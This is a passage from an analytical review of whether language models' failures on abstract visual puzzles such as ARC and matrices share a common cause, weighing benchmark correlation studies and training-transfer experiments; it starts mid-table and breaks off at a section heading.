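| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, block with the most models | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, block with the most benchmarks | 6 | 13 | 90% |

The first three analyses in the table include no nonverbal puzzles. Krakauer's five core benchmarks cover exam knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The ARC benchmark in his wider collection is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is a text quiz. His 90% figure therefore shows how closely scores on five text benchmarks correlate, but not whether scores on matrix or coloured-grid puzzles correlate with them.

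### Effort as a common cause

The strictest version of the separate-skills view is easy to refute. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes it out as a statistical model in which each benchmark measures an ability of its own:

score = loading × the benchmark's own ability + error

Scores on different benchmarks have correlations of around 0.7. If the abilities they test were uncorrelated, the scores should be uncorrelated too. The correlations therefore rule out this view, which the paper calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

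Anyone who thinks these skills are separate has to explain why they improve together. The obvious explanation is developers' effort. A company with more computing power, data and staff can make its model better at mathematics, programming and puzzles, even if it has to work on each one separately.

A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of two parts. One is the developer's overall effort, which has a variance of 4 across models. The other is a skill that only this benchmark needs, which has a variance of 1 and is independent of effort and of every other skill. Each score then has a variance of 5. Two scores have only effort in common, so their correlation is

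4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

For five such benchmarks, the first principal component would account for 84% of the variance, fairly close to Krakauer's figure. But among models whose developers put in equal effort, only the independent skills differ, so the correlation between benchmark scores is 0.

Effort is a common cause in this example because more of it raises every score, but it is not a common mechanism, since nothing inside the model connects the skills. Fixing the model's failures on matrix puzzles would not change its programming ability. Two failures share a cause in the sense that matters here only if one property of the model produces both.

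The same arithmetic would hold if the part with a variance of 4 were a general reasoning ability inside the model. The scores would look the same either way, so to tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to measure effort separately and compare models that received equal amounts of it.

A study of real models seems at first to confirm the effort account. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models on document-reading tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.09 among models of equal general ability. The paper concludes that performance on one task is largely independent of performance on another after controlling for model quality.

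However, the researchers measured general ability by a model's average score on the other tasks. If a single reasoning ability produced all of a model's scores, that average would reflect it, and holding the average constant would also bring the correlations close to zero. The result suggests that one dimension accounts for most of what the tasks have in common, but it doesn't show whether that dimension is effort or ability.

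### Many small abilities

A third possible explanation comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who, as Krakauer notes, argued in 1916 that a general factor arises easily when tests draw on overlapping samples of small abilities. Process overlap theory is a more recent account of the same kind.

Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities that matter equally, and each test uses 70 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 49 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 49 ÷ 70, or 0.7. With a dozen tests, the first component will account for a little over 70% of the variance, even though only one or two abilities will probably appear in all twelve. For a language model, these abilities might include following a long instruction, keeping count and checking an answer before giving it.

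Unlike the effort account, Thomson's account places the source of the correlations inside the model. But it does not require a single ability that all reasoning uses, so a puzzle failure could come from a missing ability that matters for only some other tasks.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two possible explanations for correlated benchmark scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models can have many unrelated abilities, but scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on each ability.

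Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

Burnham analysed the benchmark data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single-number rating of models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the analyses above, and the benchmarks that mattered most had positive weights. The second component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic work, such as operating a computer, but badly at FrontierMath's hardest problems and two visual tests. One of these, VideoMME, consists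 of questions about videos. In the other, VPCT, models see a ball above some ramps and must predict where it will land.

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, as we would expect if each skill needs its own work. This pattern is consistent with the later finding that Claude Opus 4.7 solved far fewer mazes from images than from text, while GPT-5.4 had little trouble with the images.

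Burnham considers this only slight evidence for the contingent world. The second component was of borderline significance in parallel analysis. A defender of the deep world could also say that Claude models had plenty of general ability but poor vision, although this would not explain the hard mathematics results. Burnham finds it more telling that developers spend so much on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if improvement in one area spread to the others. But he accepts that this data might also be producing broad improvement.

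Even supporters of a single score do not claim that it captures everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's index, says that capabilities probably depend on a range of skills and that one model may beat another at coding but lose to it at multimodal tasks. The paper defends the single number on the grounds that it predicts most benchmark scores well, which would be true whether or not skills are separate.

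### Comparing models of similar strength

If effort produces the correlations, they should be weaker among models that received similar effort. Nobody outside the companies can measure effort precisely, but release date is a rough substitute, since later models generally benefit from more computing power and better methods. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose scores span many years will tend to correlate strongly with each other, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

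Krakauer therefore divided his models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four of his five core benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have become more specialised. He says developers at first all trained larger models on more data, then began to pursue different approaches, such as having models reason at length before answering. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis on four benchmarks, and Krakauer describes it as an observation that needs more data.

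The first component's share can also fall when the models being compared become more alike. If the variance of effort in the example above dropped from 4 to 1, the correlations would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, and the first component's share of four benchmarks would drop from 85% to about 63%. That is almost exactly Krakauer's last figure, though the relation between effort and skill would not have changed. Benchmarks that have become too easy have a similar effect, because the small differences that remain between top models are mostly noise.

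Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is also weaker than it looks. He removed the first component from the scores on the five core benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding. However, when the first component weights all the benchmarks about equally, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark must be below average on another. For five benchmarks with equal remaining variance, the average correlation must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, including competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

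His most useful test keeps all 19 models and removes the effect of release date. For each benchmark, he estimated the typical score for each release date, then analysed how far each model scored above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on individual benchmarks. After he removed its effect, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. General progress over time therefore explains only part of the correlation between scores.

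The remaining 77% could still reflect effort, because two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets. Model size is another rough measure of effort, and in Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variance in models' general scores. That leaves most of the variance unexplained, but parameter counts don't measure the quality of the training data or how long a developer spent refining the model.

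Unequal effort can also make skills look more separate than they are. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The rankings differed when the researchers tested the models as they were, but agreed much better after every model had practised each kind of task. Some models had apparently been better prepared for one format than the other, which hid an ability common to both tests. The practice did not equalise the models' size or earlier training, so effort could still be the source of the correlation. Similarly, a model that does badly on coloured-grid puzzles may simply have had less practice with them than other models.

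### Where puzzle scores fit

Only a few analyses include puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the five benchmarks whose scores best predict a model's results on all the others, and ARC-AGI-1 was one of them. The other four were two tests of difficult academic questions, a broad knowledge test and a programming contest. Predictions of other benchmark scores from these five were typically off by about 3.9 percentage points. This result partly supplies the evidence of predictive value that Chollet said ARC lacked.

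However, ARC-AGI-1's inclusion in the set of five does not show that ARC measures a general ability. A good set needs benchmarks that complement one another, so ARC-AGI-1 may have been included because it tracks overall strength or because it measures something the other four do not. A cheaper set without it had a typical error of about 4.6 points, so predictions do not depend heavily on ARC.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives more direct evidence that puzzle scores can be separate from general ability. It tested ten models on 140 matrices from RAVEN, presented as pictures. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on eleven general benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, solved about 49% of the matrices, while GPT-5 solved 28%. But GPT-5 did better on a difficult memory task given as text, with a perfect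 score of 1.00 to Qwen3-VL's 0.76.

If puzzles expose a limit on all reasoning, and models differ in how severe that limit is, matrix scores should have risen with general ability. They didn't, which counts against the general-limit view. But ten models are a small sample. The models also had to solve the matrices from pictures, so poor perception could explain why a strong reasoner like GPT-5 did badly.

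The same study found a correlation of 0.87 between matrix scores and scores on ARC-AGI-2, which the researchers take as a sign of a distinct factor for abstract visual reasoning. This result would be important if it held up, because models usually receive ARC tasks as text, so poor vision could not explain why the same models fail both. However, the correlation is based on six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while none of the others scored above 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.65, which could easily arise by chance with five models.

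A statistical model from September 2026 is the broadest attempt to place puzzles among other skills. It covers AI models and nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. People do very well on ARC and VPCT but often score close to chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and AI models correctly on both kinds of test, so the statistical model uses more than one dimension.

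The model gives every test-taker four abilities. To predict a score on a benchmark, it multiplies each ability by a weight for how much the benchmark depends on it, adds up the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve then turns this number into an expected score between what a guesser would get and 100%. The analysts named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

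- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** questions in biology and chemistry, and advanced mathematics.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as software projects and remote freelance work.
- **Legacy question answering:** older text quizzes that recent models have mostly not taken.

The four-axis model predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than a single-axis model does. It scored about 1,000 points higher, with a standard error of 33, on expected log predictive density, a standard measure of predictive accuracy. A three-axis version was about 190 points worse than the four-axis one. This is strong evidence that one number does not describe the scores of AI models and people together.

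It is much less certain which axes are the right ones. The table behind the model has scores in only 6% of its cells, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the analysts estimated the axes from the scores alone, repeated runs produced two different sets. They got a consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less expert groups at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. In those four, the best models were below the average person on the fluid-intelligence axis, while in the other six they were above. The version without these assumptions predicted almost as well as the final one, so predictive accuracy is not much help in choosing between the sets of axes.

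The human scores may also partly explain the puzzle axis. People and models differed most on ARC and VPCT, so the two benchmarks could fall on the same axis even if models fail them for unrelated reasons. The human groups contributed only a few dozen scores, but the full dataset is small enough that these could have considerable influence.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which seems wrong for matrices and grids, where a solver who fails at any one step loses the mark. The analysts tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. The model they kept is therefore poorly suited to separating a failure of perception from a failure of reasoning.

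The puzzles in these analyses were not chosen at random. Burnham suggested testing the deep world by checking whether an unusual benchmark still correlates with general capability, but he suspected that benchmarks get attention when leading models do badly on them. ARC became famous this way. Benchmarks chosen because strong models fail them will tend to look separate from general ability, even if most other puzzles would not.

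### What correlations cannot detect

All these methods analyse differences between models, so they cannot detect a limit that affects every model equally. Similarly, comparing people's test scores would not reveal that humans can't see radio waves, because no one can. The general-limit view was originally that language models as a class lacked a capacity that reasoning requires, which would be a limit of this kind.

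If this were true, nearly all models would score close to zero on the hardest puzzles, and the small differences between them would come from luck, formatting or practice. The correlation between these scores and other benchmarks would therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim. The ARC-AGI-2 scores above come close to this situation, since five of the six models scored between about 5% and 10%.

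Correlations are better evidence about why one model does worse than another. Anyone who says GPT-5 failed more matrix puzzles than Qwen3-VL because it was worse at reasoning in general has to explain why GPT-5 did better on the memory task. But where scores do rise together, the cause could still be effort, overlapping small abilities or a single general ability.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer deliberately improves one skill. If effort alone links the scores, training a model on matrix puzzles should improve its performance only on those puzzles. If the tests draw on overlapping small abilities, the training should also bring modest gains on other tasks that use the same abilities. If there is a single general ability and the training strengthens it, the model should also get better at tasks that look nothing like a matrix puzzle,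 including those given entirely as text.

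## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

Benchmark correlations cannot separate the effects of a developer's effort from those of an ability inside the model, because models from different developers differ in both. A training experiment can hold effort fixed. The researcher trains a copy of a model on one kind of task, then tests both the copy and the original on another kind. The two were identical before the extra training, so any reliable difference between their scores must come from it, though it is often much harder to tell what that training changed.

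### Measuring transfer

To test whether training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics, a researcher needs three mathematics scores from the same starting model: one with no extra training, one after training on puzzles alone, and one after training on mathematics alone. Transfer has occurred if puzzle training raises the score above the starting model's. The score after mathematics training shows how much improvement was available.

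Most recent studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

A gain of three percentage points can be large on one test and small on another. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, therefore measure how much of the remaining gap the training closes:

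(score after − score before) ÷ (highest possible score − score before)

Improvement can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the gap to the highest possible score, and the choice can change the conclusion, as one of the studies below shows. If the highest possible score is 95%, going from 90% to 93% adds 3 points and closes 60% of the gap, while going from 40% to 50% adds 10 points but closes 18%.

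### Gains far from the training tasks

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of over 100 programs that generate problems with checkable answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on one category of problems and tested them on others. All the problems, including ARC grids, are presented as text. Empty cells in the table are combinations they did not report.

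| Test | Untrained | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | | 52.9% | | 45.6% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | | 23.2% | | 6.8% |
| Cognition (includes spatial tasks) | 11.6% | | | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| ARC | 6.5% | 4.2% | | | 4.3% |

Training on algorithms added 29.1 points in algebra and 22.3 in geometry, and training on games added 21.8 in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues take this as strong evidence of reasoning skills that transfer well beyond the training tasks.

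When the researchers trained the model on some games and tested it on a different one, its score rose only from 0% to 3.3%, even though the training raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. The training probably did not teach the model much about games. It may have taught something more basic, such as finishing a calculation or giving the answer in the required form.

ARC is the only abstract visual puzzle in the table, and its scores fell by about two points. If the training really improved reasoning, this counts against the general-limit view, because under that view ARC scores should have risen too. But the model could solve hardly any ARC tasks before the training, so the fall may be noise.

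Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report that training a model on logic puzzles improved its performance on much harder mathematics. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 on four kinds of logic puzzle, including Bridges, in which the solver connects islands on a grid. This training included no mathematics problems. The model first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger model from DeepSeek, then practised puzzles through reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning also gave a bonus for correct solutions with unusual reasoning.

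The team tested each model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The pass@32 score counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
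| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is smaller than it sounds, because pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 3% of its attempts has about a 62% chance of solving it at least once in 32. On a single attempt, the final model still failed about 97% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues defend pass@32 as a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

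On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. This weakens the case that the puzzles themselves taught the model mathematics, because the DeepSeek model had presumably learned some of its reasoning habits from mathematics and could have passed them on through its puzzle solutions.

### What the training changed

To identify these habits, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label stretches of the model's written reasoning as planning, computing, checking, backtracking and so on. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model wrote an average of 2.8 such stretches per attempt. After imitation it wrote 19.6, and the average number of checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened the runs of computing and checking but cut backtracking by 80%, which the bonus for unusual solutions reversed.

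The researchers suggest that this restored ability to abandon a failing approach explains the last seven points of improvement. Their evidence comes from 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved. The patterns they associate with recovery appeared in 3 of its 24 successful attempts and 8 of its 488 failed ones. These patterns were more common in the successes, but most successes did not contain them. The evidence is stronger that puzzle training made the model reason at greater length and check its work. Those habits would help with many tasks, whether or not the model's failures on them had a common cause.

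A similar problem arises with pictures. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into pieces, shuffled them, and trained vision-language models to work out how the pieces had been arranged. With two pieces, the untrained models did about as well as guessing. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.8% of these questions correctly when asked to reason first. But with four pieces in a square, it scored 15.2%, little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

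The same training improved the model's average score on four other visual benchmarks, which include counting and judging depth. The gain depended on whether the model had to write out its reasoning:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before jigsaw training | After jigsaw training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Answers directly | 80.0% | 80.1% |

Much of the untrained model's low score in the first row was due to written reasoning, since it already scored 80% when it answered directly. The gain in that row therefore doesn't show by itself that jigsaws taught the model something about seeing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that the models learned to ignore their reasoning during training, and warn that these gains may be superficial. There was also some transfer without written reasoning. A smaller version of the model improved from 69.6% to 73.2%, and InternVL2.5-2B improved from 61.1%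 to 71.0%, mostly because its score on one counting test rose from 51.0% to 83.5%.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, claim transfer between tasks that look even less alike. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the game Snake and on judging how far an object had rotated, and report better scores on mathematics problems with pictures. The training contained no equations or worked solutions, but the prompts included reasoning instructions, such as finding the nearest apple "by calculating Manhattan distances". Removing such instructions weakened the transfer, so the model may have improved partly because the game let it practise mathematical reasoning supplied by the prompts.

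A model can improve even when the training signal has nothing to do with the right answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards or incorrect labels improved a model nearly as much as correct ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may bring out abilities the model already has. A useful control for puzzle training would therefore reward the model at random. If its mathematics scores still rose, the increase could not be due to getting better at puzzles.

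### When the gain is in giving an answer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to the full design in *When Domains Interact*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of four domains and tested every copy on all four. In the logic problems, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The puzzles come from a collection of 36 types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

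| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on other domains raised puzzle scores by only two to four points, compared with 26.7 from training on puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training included a lot of mathematics but few puzzles, so almost any further training could bring out mathematical ability it already had.

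The science scores support a less flattering version of this explanation, in which part of the apparent transfer from logic to science is probably the model learning to give complete, readable answers. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored between 8% and 11%. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below chance. A lack of scientific knowledge alone cannot explain scores that low. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read, or run out of space before giving one.

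The finding that puzzles hardly benefit from other training also depends on how we measure the benefit. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 40.6% to 66.3% and the puzzle score from 2.05% to 5.85%. By the gap measure, it closed 43% of the gap in mathematics and 4% in puzzles. But another common measure is the odds of a right answer:

odds = share right ÷ share wrong

Mathematics training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9 in mathematics and about 3.0 in puzzles, so by this measure the transfer was complete. The puzzle figure is imprecise because so few answers were right, and learning to finish answers could also have raised it. Puzzle training multiplied the odds on puzzles by about 17, so it also taught something that training in the other domains did not. Still, a test on which models score 2% is poorly suited to showing that transfer is absent.

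Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves problems, on logic-grid puzzles from the website Logic Puzzle Baron, or on both. These are the results for the base version, which had not yet learned to follow instructions:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Coding | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22.5% | 67.5% | 17.9% | 0.3% |
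| Knights and knaves | 35.9% | 56.1% | 94.3% | 30.7% |
| Logic grids | 28.8% | 68.0% | 16.6% | 34.6% |
| Both | 29.5% | 71.4% | 89.3% | 34.7% |

Puzzle training raised mathematics scores in every case, but its effect on coding scores ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 4. Li, Pan and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not extend to coding.

The large improvement on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on, after training on knights and knaves may not show that reasoning skill transferred. Training on code raised the zebra score too, to 31.2%, and training on ordinary mathematics raised it to 21.5%. The instruction-tuned version of the model scored 31.5% with no extra training. It looks as if the base version could already solve some zebra puzzles but not present the solutions properly, and almost any training fixed that.

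The instruction-tuned version had less of this problem, so it gives a fairer test. Training it on knights and knaves puzzles raised its score on those puzzles from 10.1% to 99.1% and its mathematics average from 35.6% to 43.5%, but its score on zebra puzzles fell from 31.5% to 17.9%. If the training had strengthened a general ability to reason, the zebra puzzle score should have improved at least as much as the mathematics average, since zebra puzzles, like knights and knaves, require deduction from clues.

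The wording around a question can affect a model's score more than any of this training. After the instruction-tuned model's knights-and-knaves training, Li, Pan and colleagues gave it the same mathematics test with different prompt templates. It scored 73.2% with the template used in training and 1.8% with the standard Qwen template. The lower score does not mean that the model lost its mathematical ability, so researchers who compare a trained model with an untrained one have to check that both can answer in the format of the test.

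### Clusters of tasks and conflicts between them

Even a small change to a task can reduce transfer. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate many examples of each ARC-style rule. One rule joins separate horizontal bars into a stack, while the colours, positions and number of bars vary. In more than 1,000 runs, small language models often learned to solve new examples of the rules they were trained on. But their accuracy fell sharply when the grids were larger or smaller than in training, even though the rules were the same.

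This suggests that the models had learned regularities of the training grids along with the rule, or instead of it. The same may not be true of every kind of training. Nishat and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the models that Maniparambil and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning improved on larger versions of two of their puzzles. Nishat and colleagues also found that models sometimes solved a puzzle when asked to write a program for the rule but not when asked to draw the grid directly, so failure in one format did not always mean that a model could not work out the rule.

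Sachdeva and colleagues looked for transfer among 13 visual tasks, such as counting objects, judging which of two points is closer, and comparing artistic styles. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on each task separately and tested each trained model on the other tasks. Positive transfer increased with model size. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, nine tasks all improved one another. Four other tasks all made one another worse: detecting fake images, reasoning across several views, locating objects, and matching corresponding parts of different objects.

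A single defect in vision would not obviously produce this pattern, because repairing it should help all the tasks it affects, and there is no reason it should make four of them worse. The nine tasks also do not fit the narrower idea that models have trouble with crowded scenes. They include counting, as that idea predicts, but also comparing artistic styles and judging depth, which do not require a model to keep the features of many objects apart. However, all 13 tasks are multiple-choice, so practice with the format may have contributed to the positive transfer.

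The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of tasks that had helped with a chosen target task. For reassembling images and for locating objects, this worked better than training on the target itself. A model's score after direct training is therefore not always the best it could reach. The researchers left out the one IQ-test task in their benchmark because it had no training set, so these results don't directly address abstract puzzles.

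### Moving between text and pictures

Views of puzzle failure differ most sharply over whether reasoning learned in text should help with pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* with two skills: adding up the areas of shapes and finding the shape nearest to a target on a grid. Each skill had a text version and a picture version with the same content.

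After supervised fine-tuning on text, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved 99.8% of the grid problems when they were presented as text but 4.2% when they were presented as pictures. Reinforcement learning on text brought the picture score only to 5.2%. The team then asked whether a model could combine two skills it had practised only separately, for example by finding the shape nearest to a target and adding their areas.

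| Model and training | Combined task in text | Combined task in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no further training | 49.4% | 5.8% |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 17.4% |
| 7B, no further training | 46.4% | 13.0% |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 31.2% |

The text column shows results for models that practised in text, and the picture column shows results for models that practised with pictures. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the skills in text, so they could plan the steps. They mostly failed with pictures, which fits the poor-perception view, as does the finding that describing the picture before reasoning helped. The results for supervised fine-tuning are a reason to be cautious about negative results in general. The 3-billion-parameter model could solve half of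 the combined text problems before this training and almost none after it, although it had become nearly perfect at each skill on its own.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found more transfer by changing the training much earlier. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave each an image encoder and the same further training with pictures. Increasing the share of text that contained reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, steadily improved the models' performance on visual tasks, up to a share of about 75%. Text that described how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough.

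The benefit for visual tasks that require reasoning was similar with three image encoders. Performance on tasks that mainly require perception varied more with the encoder, and it dropped most when the researchers removed perception examples from the later training with pictures. They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and on visual training. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers could remove about 1.8 million perception examples but only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

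They also correlated four groups of visual benchmarks across 105 models of the same size. The two groups that rely more on perception correlated at 0.37, and the two that rely more on reasoning at 0.33. Correlations between perception and reasoning were close to zero or slightly negative. These correlations are far below the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found across language models of many sizes. The effort account predicts lower correlations when models receive similar resources. But small models do badly on many of these benchmarks, and the resulting noise would also lower the correlations.

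The team's largest experiment fits the division less well. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with about 33% reasoning text and one with 52%. The model with more reasoning text scored 2.7 points higher on general perception and 2.1 higher on reading text and charts, but only 0.7 higher on knowledge-based reasoning and 0.3 higher on the group that includes counting, spatial problems and IQ puzzles. If reasoning text mainly improved visual reasoning, the last two groups should have shown the larger gains. This was a single comparison, and the mixtures also differed in other ways.

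Still, the study shows why asking whether puzzle failures have a shared cause combines two questions. A model might fail to find rules in puzzles for the same reason that it reasons badly in text, and it might misread puzzles for the same reason that it misreads charts. Both could be true of one model, and each problem would need different training.

The division also helps to reconcile the two studies. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their text-trained models on pictures without first training them on pictures, and the models failed. Han, Tong and colleagues always trained theirs on pictures before testing them. When Li, Zhang and colleagues did the same, text training did help. Their smaller model reached 64.4% on picture grids after training on text and then pictures, compared with 49.6% after training on pictures alone. Reasoning learned in text seems to help with visual tasks once a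 model has learned to connect it to pictures.

### A shared remedy and a shared cause

Even if training on puzzles did improve a model's mathematics, and better formatting did not explain the improvement, the two kinds of failure could still have different causes. Paracetamol relieves both a headache from a cold and the pain of a sprained ankle, though the two have different causes. Similarly, training on puzzles could teach a model to check its answers, which can reduce errors in both puzzles and mathematics even if the errors arise for different reasons.

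Gains on old test questions are also hard to interpret. If a model saw a mathematics benchmark's problems during its original training, further training on puzzles may make it better at retrieving the answers, even if the puzzle training contained no mathematics.

Nearly all these experiments also used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial systems. Since Sachdeva and colleagues found more positive transfer in larger models, the results may understate how much today's leading models would gain. None of the experiments trained a model on matrices or Bongard problems and then tested its reasoning in text, which would be the most direct test of the general-limit view. The work on training models to point at objects has the same gap, since it tested each model only on harder versions of its own task.

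Research on people shows that even that test could mislead if it found no transfer. People usually score higher when they take an intelligence test a second time. In *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier combined 64 studies of such gains, with about 27,000 participants. If practice raised general ability, or *g*, scores should rise most on the tests that depend most on *g*. They found the reverse, with a correlation of −1.00 between a test's *g* loading and its gain. The perfect correlation is partly due to the statistical corrections they applied, but it gives no sign that practice raised *g*. They also examined students in South Africa who had been trained on Raven's matrices. The students' scores rose, and the items became less closely related to *g*.

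Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, studied what people learn from practice by tracking the eye movements of 35 people who took an advanced version of Raven's matrices twice. Changes in how people scanned the puzzles accounted for about a third of the variation in how much their scores improved. Once the researchers allowed for these changes, the remaining improvement was not statistically significant.

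Psychologists do not conclude from such results that matrices are unrelated to general ability in people who have not practised. Practice gives people another way to raise their scores, which makes the scores a weaker measure of that ability. The same could happen to a model. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 for a model trained from scratch only on ARC, so a system can become good at these puzzles without being able to read. If a language model learned to solve them in a similarly narrow way, its reasoning on other tasks would stay the same, even if a general weakness had caused its original failures.

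## What happened when models began to solve the puzzles

Within about two years, language models went from failing nearly every ARC task to solving nearly all of them. This rise is a natural experiment for the four views, which imply different things about what else should have changed. If the failures reflected a general limit, models should have been weak at other kinds of reasoning while they failed the puzzles, and improved at them when they began to solve the puzzles. If the trouble was vision, models that have mastered ARC as text should still fail puzzles given as pictures. If the skills are separate, success on one version of ARC need not bring success on the next version or on matrix puzzles.

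The experiment is messy because developers changed their models' size, training data and reasoning time, often all at once, and published little about any of these changes.

### How the scores rose

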